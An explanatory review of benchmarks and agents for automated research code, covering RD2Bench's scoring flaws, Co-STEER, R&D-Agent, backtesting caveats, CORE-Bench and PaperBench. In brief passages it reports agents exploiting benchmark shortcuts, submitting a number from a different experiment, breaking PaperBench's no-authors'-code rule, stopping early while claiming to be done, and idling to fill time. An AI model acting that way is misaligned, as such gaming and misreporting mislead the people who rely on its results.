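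The mid-price of a stock shows why both are useful. It is the average of the highest price that any buyer offers and the lowest that any seller accepts. If buyers offer 9.90 and sellers want 10.10, the mid-price is (9.90 + 10.10) / 2 = 10. Suppose a program adds the two prices but forgets to divide by two, so every value is exactly twice the reference. Another program is correct except for one corrupted value:

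| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Correlation | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | | |
| Division forgotten | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| One corrupted value | 1,000 | 11 | 12 | 13 | −0.77 | 0.75 |

Doubling every value doesn't change the correlation, so the doubled values get a perfect score. The mistake wouldn't affect someone who only ranks stocks by the factor, because doubling preserves the order, but someone who subtracts the mid-price from the latest sale price would get a meaningless result.

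The workshop paper contains real cases of this pattern. On two measures of volatility (how much a price fluctuates), GPT-4-turbo's best correlation was 1.000 and its best value accuracy was 0.000. A difference in scale, such as volatility per year instead of per day, would produce these scores, but the paper does not identify the cause. Only one of the 11 formulas had a best value accuracy above 0.005, at 0.744. The revised paper still defines value accuracy but no longer reports it in its tables, so the high correlations there do not show that the values were right.

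The tolerance is also absolute rather than proportional. Ordinary rounding error can exceed it when a market value is in the hundreds of billions, while a program that returned only zeros would pass if all of a factor's values were smaller than a millionth.

### A formula that cannot give full marks

For neural networks, the test compares the output of each layer with that of the reference network. One score covers the shape of the output (how many rows and columns of numbers it has) and another covers the numbers themselves. Both use the same formula,

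*S = 1 / (1 + e<sup>d</sup>)*,

where *d* is the average absolute difference. The final score is a weighted average in which each layer counts 1.1 times as much as the one before it. In a network with three layers, the weights are about 30%, 33% and 37%.

If the two outputs match perfectly, *d* is 0 and *e*<sup>0</sup> is 1, so *S* is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Any difference lowers *S*, so 0.5 is the highest possible score, yet the results include several scores of 1.00. Chen and colleagues must have used a different formula from the one they printed. Doubling *S* would give 1 for a perfect match, but they don't mention doing this. The scores can still rank the models, but we can't tell how large an error a score of 0.68 represents.

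### Results from 2024

These are the average scores in the revised paper. The network scores are averages over the six designs, and a dash means the paper gives no score.

| Model | Extraction, F1 | Formulas, execution | Formulas, correlation | Networks, execution | Networks, values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.809 | 80% | 0.57 | 83% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.818 | – | – | 80% | 0.65 |
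| Llama 3 70B | 0.869 | – | – | 81% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.857 | – | – | 15% | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | 63% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Phi-3 | 0.688 | 12% | 0.08 | – | – |

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extracted methods about as well as GPT-4-turbo but could rarely write a network that ran. The differences in extraction scores between the top four models mean little. Every precision score is a multiple of one-eleventh, which suggests the test had about eleven items, and GPT-4-turbo's precision differs from Llama 3's by only one item.

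GPT-4-turbo's scores on the formulas do not simply fall with difficulty:

| Difficulty | Execution | Format | Average correlation | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | 29% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Medium | 84% | 52% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Hard | 74% | 32% | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The average correlation was lower for easy formulas than for medium ones because the code for two easy formulas never produced output in the right format, and RD2Bench counts a missing correlation as zero. Two hard formulas had the same problem. Without these four, the averages are 0.85 for easy formulas, 0.71 for medium and 0.44 for hard, so more complex logic did lead to more errors.

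Format was the most common obstacle. On high-frequency data, only 10 of 180 attempts had the right format. Some of the perfect correlations on this data come from very few attempts. For example, the score of 1.000 for a measure of "liquidity imbalance" seems to come from a single success in 20 attempts.

Among the networks, GPT-4-turbo scored 1.00 for values on PMLP, the simplest design, and 0.09 on ViSNet, the only hard one.

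Chen and colleagues read the code to find out why GPT-4 failed. When a formula required volatility, the model always used volume, the number of shares traded, because the two data columns had similar descriptions. With a more detailed description in the prompt, more than 99% of the values were correct. This is one example rather than a controlled experiment, but it fits Ma and colleagues' later finding that programs became far more faithful once the missing detail was supplied.

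Other errors came from conventions that finance professionals take for granted. GPT-4 computed growth as a difference where the reference used a percentage change. One formula called for "IndNeutralize", which subtracts the industry average from a stock's value. GPT-4 wrote an empty function with that name and a comment asking the user to fill it in.

The scores date from early 2024 and depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-3.5's code ran in about 1% of attempts on the workshop paper's 11 formulas and in 63% on the revised set.

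### Reference answers that differ from the text

Some apparent errors may come from the benchmark itself. *Benchmark*, a page in the documentation for the team's RD-Agent software, shows three sample tasks with their reference code, and in all three the code doesn't match the description.

The "PB_ROE" factor, which also appears in the revised paper, is the clearest case. Its formula ranks stocks by PB, the ratio of share price to book value, and subtracts their rank by return on equity. The reference code instead ranks a column called "B/P", presumably the inverse ratio, which would put the stocks in the opposite order. If three stocks rank 1, 2 and 3 by PB and 1, 3 and 2 by return on equity, the written formula gives 0, −1 and 1, while the reference code gives 2, −1 and −1. The correlation between these two results is zero, as it is for any number of stocks when there are no ties or missing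 values.

A model that followed the formula would therefore appear to have failed completely, while one that carelessly used the B/P column would get full marks. In another sample, the formula averages a change in turnover over all stocks, giving one number for the whole market, but the code returns a number for each stock. The documentation does not show how many of the benchmark's tasks have such problems, but it is a bad sign that all three samples do, given how many people checked the annotations.

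### Familiar methods and useful ones

Even with perfect reference answers, 27 related formulas and six networks would be a small sample, and nearly all the evidence about building data comes from finance. The models may also have seen the answers in training. The names "alpha053" and "Alpha#70" seem to refer to *101 Formulaic Alphas*, a numbered list of trading formulas that Zura Kakushadze published in 2016. The problem is more serious for the networks, because the reference code for all six comes from PyTorch Geometric, a public library that the prompt tells the model to use. A model could have memorised the code or perhaps even imported it, and Chen and colleagues describe no check for either.

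RD2Bench also does not test whether a factor is useful, so a program gets full marks for correctly reproducing a formula that predicts nothing. Later benchmarks measure results instead. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) has models write code for factors and trading strategies, then runs the code on past prices to measure returns and risk. Outside finance, *RSIBench-Data* (2026) tests whether an agent can improve the data used to train another model, while the training and evaluation software stays the same.

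*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that working code can fall far short of a useful result. Nine recent models built features from raw records of orders and trades in 3,042 Chinese stocks. They could test up to five strategies on data from 2022 and 2023, then had to choose one to run on unseen data from 2024. Across 38 combinations of model and reasoning effort, 13 strategies made money and only one beat the market, with a return of 18.4% against 17.1%. Most of the models could rank stocks slightly better than chance, but the stocks they ranked highest were often not the ones that rose most.

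Profit is no substitute for a reference answer, however, because a program that miscalculates a factor can still make money by luck.

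## Co-STEER and R&D-Agent: agents that learn to implement by practice

The models in RD2Bench wrote each program in one go, so solving one formula could not help them with the next. Human developers improve with practice, and Microsoft Research Asia built two agents designed to do the same. Co-STEER, from July 2024, implements methods that people have already described, while R&D-Agent, from 2025, also proposes the methods.

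### Many methods and few attempts

Yang and colleagues call Co-STEER's task automatic data-centric development. The agent gets descriptions of many candidate methods but only a limited number of attempts, and it has to complete as many correct implementations as it can. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the quality of the finished program for method *i*, *a<sub>i</sub>* the number of attempts spent on it and *B* the total number allowed, the aim is to make

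*q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> + … + q<sub>N</sub>*

as large as possible while keeping *a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>N</sub> ≤ B*. The paper *Leveraging Large Language Model for Automatic Evolving of Industrial Data-Centric R&D Cycle* had set a similar goal in 2023, to find the best experiment within a limited number of trials.

The order of the methods matters because the agent learns as it goes. Suppose method A takes three attempts and method B takes six, but B takes only two once the agent has solved A. An agent limited to five attempts finishes both methods if it starts with A, but neither if it starts with B.

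Financial factors often depend on one another in this way. "PB_ROE" compares two rankings of each stock, and "PB_ROE_movement" combines that comparison with recent changes in return on equity, so code for the first is useful for the second.

### Choosing what to try first

Co-STEER has a scheduling agent and an implementation agent. The scheduling agent reads all the descriptions and draws a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that A is simpler and that solving it would help with B. It must give a reason for each arrow. In a published example, arrows lead from PB_ROE to five other factors. The agent chose to start with PB_ROE, the mid-price, and a variant of PB_ROE that divides one of its two rankings by two.

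After each round, the scheduling agent reads the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. If a factor keeps failing, the agent treats it as difficult and moves simpler ones forward. Its prompt also suggests dropping factors that have failed repeatedly, which should help it avoid the 13 that nobody could implement.

### Looking up the error instead of the task

The implementation agent writes a program, runs it, reads the feedback and tries again. When it completes a task, it stores the final program together with the failed attempts, the error messages and the repairs.

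Many systems help a model with a new task by showing it similar past tasks. Co-STEER also searches for similar errors. Code for two factors that measure unrelated things can fail in the same way if both use a table that labels each row with a date and a stock.

The date error described earlier, which GPT-4 kept repeating, is an example. Co-STEER turned the error message into a list of numbers, much as Coscientist did with its robot manual, and looked for stored errors with similar numbers. It found the same problem in a different task, along with the line of code that had solved it, `df.index.get_level_values('datetime').date`.

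Co-STEER gets feedback from Python's error messages and a language model's critique of its code. In an initial phase, it can also compare its programs with expert-written solutions. It has no such solutions for new tasks, so it may count a program that runs but computes the wrong quantity as a success.

The appendix seems to contain such a mistake. An agent working on a volatility factor got an error about row labels, and Co-STEER retrieved a solved factor that measures changes in a stock's turnover rate. The stored program divides the money traded by the number of shares traded, which gives the average share price, not the turnover rate. The program could still help with the row labels, but the prompt also presented it as correct code for a similar factor, so the agent could have copied the mistake.

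### How much practice helped

Yang and colleagues compared Co-STEER with five other ways of prompting GPT-4-turbo:

| Method | Execution | Format | Average correlation | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot (shows solved examples) | 73% | 43% | 0.454 | 0.562 |
| Chain of thought (reasons before coding) | 83% | 43% | 0.336 | 0.538 |
| Reflexion (criticises its work and retries) | 82% | 40% | 0.269 | 0.550 |
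| Self-Debugging (analyses and fixes its code) | 37% | 26% | 0.232 | 0.539 |
| Self-Planning (writes a plan first) | 58% | 21% | 0.119 | 0.341 |
| Co-STEER | 89% | 61% | 0.646 | 0.887 |

Co-STEER's reported gain in average correlation over the best alternative is 44.5%, but the printed correlations, 0.646 and 0.454, give about 42%. That alternative, which shows the model a few solved tasks, beat both methods that correct their own code. This supports the idea that GPT-4-turbo lacked knowledge of the field more than skill at debugging.

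The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The paper describes a test on 27 factors, but its appendix lists only nine, and the averages above exactly match the averages of those nine. Co-STEER had a higher average correlation than few-shot prompting on five of them, a lower one on three and the same on one. Its overall gain depends on two factors, the liquidity imbalance and a price-volume formula. Across the other seven, its average was lower than few-shot prompting's. The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to know whether a second run would give the same result.

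The correlations may also overstate how well few-shot prompting works, because they seem to leave out attempts with no usable output. On "ROE_movement", few-shot prompting had a correlation of 1.000, but only one of its ten attempts had the right format. Co-STEER had a correlation of 0.451, with nine of ten attempts in the right format.

Another problem is that Yang and colleagues do not test Co-STEER without the small collection of expert solutions it starts with, or with its memory switched off. We therefore cannot tell from the results how much of the gain came from practice and how much from the expert solutions.

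They did test the scheduling agent, by comparing its order with a random one for four different numbers of methods. Each cell gives the score for the random order and then for the learned order:

| Methods to implement | Execution | Format | Average correlation | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.522 → 0.765 | 0.400 → 0.259 | 0.211 → 0.280 | 0.444 → 0.515 |
| 10 | 0.567 → 0.815 | 0.289 → 0.358 | 0.417 → 0.519 | 0.655 → 0.778 |
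| 15 | 0.856 → 0.856 | 0.544 → 0.556 | 0.594 → 0.584 | 0.778 → 0.872 |
| 20 | 0.911 → 0.878 | 0.589 → 0.567 | 0.532 → 0.792 | 0.778 → 0.987 |

The learned order beat the random order in 11 of the 16 cells, lost in four and tied in one. Over the four rows, its average correlation was 24% higher. The largest gain came with 20 methods, and about 85% of it came from two factors, the mid-price and the "micro-price". Both had no correlation under the random order and a perfect correlation under the learned order. But under the learned order, only one of ten mid-price attempts and two of ten micro-price attempts had the right format, so chance could easily have changed the result.

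The aim was to complete as many tasks as possible, but none of the tables shows how many were completed or how often the scheduling agent avoided the 13 impossible factors. Order probably matters, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much.

### One agent proposes and another codes

Xu Yang, the first author of the Co-STEER paper, also led the work on *R&D-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a broader system that pairs a research agent that proposes ideas with a development agent that turns them into working code. The team tested it on MLE-bench, the set of 75 past machine-learning competitions. Each competition supplies the problem, data and metric, so the research agent only has to think of a method.

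The research agent first identifies the main problem with the current solution, then forms a hypothesis about what would help. If the data are a series of measurements over time, for example, it might hypothesize that the solution misses patterns across time and suggest a network designed to retain earlier values. It writes several ideas, and a language model picks one to test. Early in the run it prefers new ideas that need few resources to test, and later it refines the best solutions with techniques that need more.

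The development agent writes the program and debugs it on a small sample of the data, so mistakes show up quickly. Once the program works, the agent runs it on the full data and scores it. The system runs several lines of work in parallel and combines their best parts at the end.

These lines of work can borrow ideas from one another. For a new idea *i* and a stored idea *j*, R&D-Agent computes

*U = α × S × e<sup>−γL</sup> + β × tanh(Δ)*,

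where *S* is how similar the two ideas are in meaning, *Δ* compares their scores and *L* is the number of steps taken so far. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* set the weight of each part. The chance of borrowing idea *j* is proportional to *e<sup>U</sup>*. If *γ* were 0.5, the factor that multiplies similarity would fall from 0.61 after one step to 0.05 after six, so each line would borrow related ideas early on and high-scoring ideas later.

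With GPT-5, R&D-Agent's scores would have won at least a bronze medal in 35.1% of the competitions. It had 12 hours per competition and one V100, an older graphics processor. ML-Master, another agent, reached 16.9% with the same model and hardware. The comparison may be unfair to ML-Master, which reached 29.3% with a different model and a faster processor.

### Which role mattered more

The team also tried different models in the two roles. These are the shares of competitions with a medal:

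| | GPT-4.1 writes the code | o3 writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 proposes ideas** | 18.6% | not tested |
| **o3 proposes ideas** | 29.3% | 25.3% |

With GPT-4.1 still writing the code, switching to o3 for the ideas raised the number of medals from about 14 to 22, which is good evidence that better ideas helped. More surprisingly, o3 did worse than GPT-4.1 as the coder. Microsoft says the mixed version was partly meant to shorten each round, so GPT-4.1 may have done better by fitting more attempts into the 12 hours rather than by writing better code.

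Yang and colleagues see a synergy between the two models, but they would need the missing combination to show one. If the choice of proposer and the choice of coder had separate effects that simply add up, that combination would score

*18.6 + 25.3 − 29.3 = 14.6%*.

Only a different score would show that the effect of one choice depends on the other.

The team also replaced one part of R&D-Agent at a time with a simpler version, using GPT-5 for both roles:

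| Part simplified | Role | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.1% |
| Planning over time | Research | 26.7% |
| Parallel lines of work | Research | 25.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning about ideas | Research | 26.7% |
| Shared memory | Research | 32.0% |
| Debugging on a small sample | Development | 24.0% |
| Common method of evaluation | Development | 30.7% |

Simplifying the debugging caused the largest loss, so development seems to matter at least as much as ideas here. The larger losses differ very little, though, given that one competition is worth 1.3 percentage points and each simplified version was run only once.

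Some of the labels are also misleading. Running parallel lines of work is part of the "research" role, but it mostly lets the system try more programs. Without it, the average number of rounds fell from 45.9 to 19.4, while the share of rounds that improved the solution barely changed. Simplifying the reasoning is a better test of ideas. With simpler reasoning, the system completed more rounds (55.3), but only 23.0% improved the solution, compared with 41.1% before.

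Development was the more expensive role. Each competition cost $6.99 for research and $13.75 for development, or about $1,560 for all 75.

The team also gave the research agent notebooks and discussions from 85 other competitions to test whether experience from other tasks would help. The medal rate fell from 35.1% to 32.0%. The drop was largest on easy competitions, from 68.2% to 54.6%, but the rate rose on the hardest ones, from 22.2% to 26.7%. The team suspects that recent models already know the standard methods and that the extra material distracts them. Co-STEER used a weaker model on more specialised tasks and looked up repairs for specific errors, so its memory may have helped for reasons that no longer apply to ordinary competitions.

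Splitting the roles may not be necessary. *Operand Quant* (2025) describes a single agent that does all the work in one continuous context, and reports that this can beat systems with separate roles on MLE-bench.

### Testing the factors on past prices

R&D-Agent(Q), the finance version, uses Co-STEER as its coder. *R&D-Agent-Quant* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with five parts. The first sets out the available data, the required output and the software for testing. The second proposes a hypothesis based on earlier results. In the third, Co-STEER turns the hypothesis into code, with up to ten attempts per task. The fourth discards any new factor whose correlation with an existing one is 0.99 or higher, then runs a backtest, which calculates what a trading strategy would have earned on past prices. The fifth compares the result with the best so far and writes feedback for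 the next round.

The fifth part also decides whether to work next on the factors or on the model that uses them to predict returns. For this it uses a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, which learns from experience which of several options pays best:

1. It describes the current strategy with eight numbers, such as its return and its largest loss.
2. For each option, it keeps an estimate of how these numbers relate to further improvement, including how uncertain that estimate is.
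3. It draws a random guess from each estimate and picks the option with the higher predicted gain.
4. It runs the experiment and updates the estimate for that option.

The algorithm still occasionally tries options with few past trials because its guesses about them vary widely. With o3-mini, the final strategy earned 14.2% a year when the bandit chose, 10.1% when a language model chose, and 9.0% when the choice was random. This supports Co-STEER's premise that order matters, although these figures also lack error bars.

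The paper also counts how many rounds were valid and how many of those beat the best result so far:

| What the agent worked on | Model | Rounds | Valid | New best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | GPT-4o | 36 | 33 | 9 |
| Prediction models | GPT-4o | 23 | 12 | 5 |
| Both | GPT-4o | 38 | 22 | 8 |
| Factors | o3-mini | 28 | 16 | 6 |
| Prediction models | o3-mini | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Both | o3-mini | 44 | 24 | 8 |

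These counts give a rough estimate of *p*, the share of ideas that work, and *q*, the share that the system tests properly. Of 199 rounds, 122 were valid, so *q* is about 0.61. Of those 122, 43 set a new best, so *p* is about 0.35. Making every round valid would multiply the number of improvements by 1.6, while making every valid round an improvement would multiply it by 2.8. By this measure, ideas limited R&D-Agent(Q) more than development did.

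The estimate assumes that a valid round tested its idea correctly. If Co-STEER coded some ideas wrongly but still got a result, part of the low *p* is due to development. Setting a new best also gets harder as the strategy improves, so *p* would fall over time even if the ideas stayed equally good.

### What a backtest proves

The main test used the stock prices of 300 large Chinese companies from January 2017 to August 2020. The best version of R&D-Agent(Q) earned 14.2% a year, compared with 5.7% for a standard library of 158 factors and 9.8% for the best existing prediction model. A run cost less than $10. Improving factors and models together was not always better, however. With GPT-4o, the combined system ran for 12 hours and earned 11.4% a year, while the version that improved only the factors ran for six hours and earned 14.6%.

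Unlike RD2Bench, a backtest tests usefulness. A profitable backtest shows that the code ran and that the strategy would have made money in the years tested, under the assumed trading rules and costs, but not that the hypothesis behind a factor was right or that the strategy will make money in the future.

One concern is that the language models' training data may have included information about the test period. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, years after the period ended. Li and colleagues reply that the model was given only descriptions of the data, never the prices or the dates of the test. But its training data may have included text about which kinds of factors worked in those years, which it could use without the prices.

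Another test used prices from January 2024 to June 2025. Its results with GPT-4o are more convincing than the earlier ones because the model's training data could not have included these prices. With GPT-4o, the combined system earned 13.6% a year on 500 Chinese stocks and 23.3% on the US stocks in the Nasdaq 100, while the best alternatives earned 5.6% and 7.6%. The other model, o4-mini, has training data up to June 2024, which overlaps with the first five months of the test.

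In the Nasdaq test, both versions of the combined system earned more than any alternative, yet 10 of the 13 alternatives were better than either version at ranking the stocks by future returns. A portfolio of only 20 stocks can do well despite a poor overall ranking if the top of the list is good, or because a few stocks happened to rise a lot. Eighteen months is a short time to tell these explanations apart.

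Another concern is choosing the best of many attempts. Li and colleagues measure risk-adjusted performance with the information ratio, which is the average daily return above a risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation and scaled to a year. For a strategy with no skill, this ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of years. The best of 24 independent strategies lies on average 1.95 standard deviations above zero, so over the 3.6 years of the main test it would have a ratio of about

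*1.95 / √3.6 ≈ 1.0*

by luck alone. The combined system with o3-mini had 24 valid rounds and a ratio of 1.74. This kind of luck could therefore explain a good part of the result but probably not all of it. The comparison matters only if the agent chose among its strategies using the same years as the final test. Li and colleagues set aside separate years for validation, but their description of the loop does not specify which years its backtests used.

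*QRAFTI* (Lim, Muthuraman and Sury, 2026) includes a check for this data-mining bias among the normal steps of financial research. A comparison with holding the market index, which the results tables lack, would also help. In *Quant-Arena*, nearly all the profitable strategies earned less than the market.

### Later work

Nearly all the published scores for Co-STEER and R&D-Agent come from the teams that built them. Outside researchers have extended the software, but their extensions don't independently test those scores. For example, *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) returns to Co-STEER's idea of learning from stored cases by adding a lasting memory to R&D-Agent. It uses a small language model that can run on a local computer.

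The Microsoft project has two successors from 2026. FT-Agent prepares data and uses them to adapt a language model to a particular field. Gome, introduced in *Reasoning as Gradient*, searches for better solutions by reasoning about a result to decide what to change next. Many other agents instead grow a tree of alternative programs and continue from those with the best scores. In experiments with ten models, the tree worked better for weak models, because trying many alternatives made up for their unreliable reasoning. Gome worked better for strong models, and its advantage grew with model strength. Gome's medal rate on MLE-bench was 35.1%, the same as R&D-Agent's.

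In finance, Lim and colleagues made development easier by giving their agents ready-made tools for loading data and building factors. On multi-step tasks, agents that combined these tools and reviewed their plans did better than agents that only wrote new code. Ready-made tools prevent many of the mistakes that Co-STEER had to learn from, but they help less when a method needs something they do not provide.

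Other benchmarks test agents on data-centric development beyond financial formulas. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) introduces Curation-Bench, in which agents find, code and revise rules for selecting training data. Agents are scored on how well a model performs after training on the data they select. *RSIBench-Data* compares four agents on six benchmarks, giving each agent the same model to train and the same budget. An agent can make several attempts but must choose one trained model at the end, and its final score is that model's result on the test set.

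## Benchmarks of research code and how fast scores have risen

R&D-Agent's medal rate of 35.1% on MLE-bench was soon out of date. The best score on that set of past competitions rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. Scores on other benchmarks of research code have risen quickly too, but the benchmarks differ in how much of the work they leave to the agent:

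| What the agent gets | Benchmark | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A problem, data and a scoring rule | MLE-bench | Find any method that scores well |
| The authors' code and data | CORE-Bench | Get the code to run and report a result |
| A paper and most of its code | SciReplicate-Bench, LMR-Bench, ResearchCodeBench | Write the missing part |
| Only the paper | PaperBench | Write all the code, run it and match the results |

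An MLE-bench score is good evidence of engineering skill, because the agent has to load the data, train models and fix errors within a time limit. It is weaker evidence that an agent can develop a particular idea, because the agent can use any method that scores well. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) also consider many such competitions dated and fairly simple compared with current machine-learning research.

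### Rerunning the authors' code

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published results. In each task, the agent gets the code and data of one paper from computer science, medicine or the social sciences and must answer a question about a result, such as which study group had the highest median on a heart measurement. At the hardest level, the agent gets no set-up files or commands and has to work out how to run the code. In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of these hardest tasks. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that by late 2025 a newer model had reached 78% and the maintainers considered the benchmark solved.

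In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined what such high scores meant. They searched the best agents' logs, partly with a language model, and found 15 errors in the 45 tasks, including wrong reference answers. They also found 20 tasks that allowed a shortcut. For example, an agent could read the answer from a previously saved file without running any code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

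The team corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. One agent solved all 39 and five others solved 38. With so few tasks, an agent with a true success rate of about 91% could still solve them all, so the benchmark can no longer rank the best agents by accuracy. On a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, two of twelve agents solved all 19.

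Scores still depended heavily on the scaffold as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the perfect score in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved only 51.3% of the tasks in the same scaffold, compared with 94.9% in OpenAI's own Codex.

In the logs, agents also did better when they kept the authors' code. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded in 95.2% of runs, while those that gave up on the code and wrote their own succeeded in 67.8%. The gap was about as large on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, which suggests it doesn't arise only because agents rewrite the hardest programs. In one failed run, GPT-5.4 could not find the input data, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

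### A small randomised experiment on speed

Nadgir and colleagues also tested how much time an agent saves a person. Five of them tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half in machine learning and half in the social sciences. Each person attempted ten papers, five alone and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex, assigned at random. When working alone, they could search the web but not use generative AI. Each session had a three-hour limit.

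There were 50 sessions, 25 with an agent and 25 without. The sessions without an agent lasted an estimated 2.11 times as long (p = 0.002). The true difference is probably larger, because five of those sessions reached the time limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent needed no help after a person had started it.

The experiment's major gap is that nobody checked whether the reproductions were correct. The team had no verified answers other than the papers themselves, and it had deliberately included two papers whose results earlier reproducers could not fully match. The speed-up therefore refers only to the time taken to finish a session, and some faster sessions may have ended with a wrong answer. All five participants also knew the purpose of the study.

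### Writing the missing part

ResearchCodeBench, SciReplicate-Bench and LMR-Bench remove part of a paper's code and have an agent write the missing part. The remaining code determines many of the choices that a written idea leaves open, such as the data format, so these benchmarks focus on the single step of implementing a described method.

Benchmarks of research code differ in how they grade the code. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches. ResearchCodeBench uses unit tests, which compare a program's output with the known answer for certain inputs. SciReplicate-Bench measures how similar the new code is to the original, and LMR-Bench uses a judge. Unit tests miss errors on inputs they do not cover, a similarity score penalises correct code that looks different, and a judge may overlook a wrong sign in an equation.

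SciReplicate-Bench also runs the code. Zhu and colleagues gave a best pass rate of 39% for it, but that score dates from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. *NatureBench* (2026) mentions a related benchmark, AutoExperiment, that removes more and more of the code until the agent has only the paper, as in PaperBench.

### How PaperBench builds a score

OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent receives the paper and clarifications from its authors that fill some of the gaps in the text. It may use the internet but not the authors' code. Starace and colleagues found that the agent had broken this rule in 10 of their 646 runs, and they gave those runs a score of zero.

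The agent has to submit its code with a script that runs every experiment. The evaluators run this script on a fresh computer so they can distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

A rubric for each paper divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements, like the branches of a tree. The team wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks, and kept dividing until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such items. Counting the branching points as well, the smallest tree has 94 parts and the largest has 2,551. Each item is of one of three types:

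- **Code development:** the source code appears to implement something correctly, such as the procedure for generating a model's predictions.
- **Execution:** the script has run a particular experiment and recorded its results.
- **Result match:** the recorded results agree with a finding in the paper, for example that removing one component of the method lowers its accuracy.

An item scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if not. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it,

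*S = (w<sub>1</sub>S<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>S<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>S<sub>n</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>)*,

where the weights reflect how important each part is to the paper, not how hard it is.

In an invented tree for a paper whose new method beats a baseline, the branch for the new method has weight 2 and the branch for the baseline has weight 1. Agent A writes correct code, but its script crashes at the start. Agent B's script runs everything, but the new method does not beat the baseline.

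| Branch | Item | Type | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | Code for the method | Code development | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New method | Training and testing completed | Execution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New method | Higher accuracy than the baseline | Result match | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | Code for the baseline | Code development | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline | Training and testing completed | Execution | 1 | 0 | 1 |

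Agent A gets 1/4 for the new method and 1/2 for the baseline, so its total is

*(2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.5) / 3 ≈ 33%*,

although none of its experiments ran. Agent B gets 1/2 and 1, for a total of

*(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3 ≈ 67%*,

without replicating the paper's finding. Starace and colleagues included the partial marks deliberately, so that the benchmark could register gradual progress. The drawback is that a total of 33% could mean a third of the results or no results at all.

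### The scores of 2025

In the main test of April 2025, agents had up to 12 hours per paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, nearly all of it for code development, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. The agents' scripts were allowed to run for 12 hours but finished in 5.5 minutes on average, so most cannot have repeated the papers' longer experiments.

Many agents stopped early and reported that they had finished or could not continue. With a different scaffold that prevented early stopping and prompted the models to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%.

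Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but gained little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because it uses the best of three attempts and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

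A score of 100% is not a realistic standard for people either. The authors' own code for these papers is often incomplete or buggy. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project in which a researcher tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from their text and succeeded with 63.5%.

### What a score of 93% measured

By August 2026, a list of benchmark results gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max 93.0% on PaperBench. This is more than four times the original record, but the two scores are not directly comparable. According to a note on the model's official page, the test ran in "Code-Dev mode", a cheaper variant in which nobody runs the submission and the judge grades only the code-development items. Agents A and B in the invented example would both score 100% in this mode.

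The right comparison is therefore with o1, which scored 43.4% on this variant in 2025, and the improvement in about 16 months is still large. In Qwen's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 90.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 88.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 80.3% and Qwen's own previous model 64.8%. Current models can evidently write code that looks like a correct implementation of most of a paper.

A high score for code does not imply a high score on the full test. For o1, the two scores correlated at only 0.48, and the best straight line through them was

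*full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05*.

On that line, a code-only score of 93% would correspond to a full score of about 47%. This is only a rough guess, because the line describes one older model with much lower scores. Qwen's page lists no scores on the full test.

Giving agents more time might not raise their scores much. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including three PaperBench papers, and told them how long to work. For each task, the longest requested time was usually 16 times the shortest. GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer when asked to, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose logs the researchers could classify, the agent paused to use up the time after it appeared to have finished.

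### Code that runs and code that is faithful

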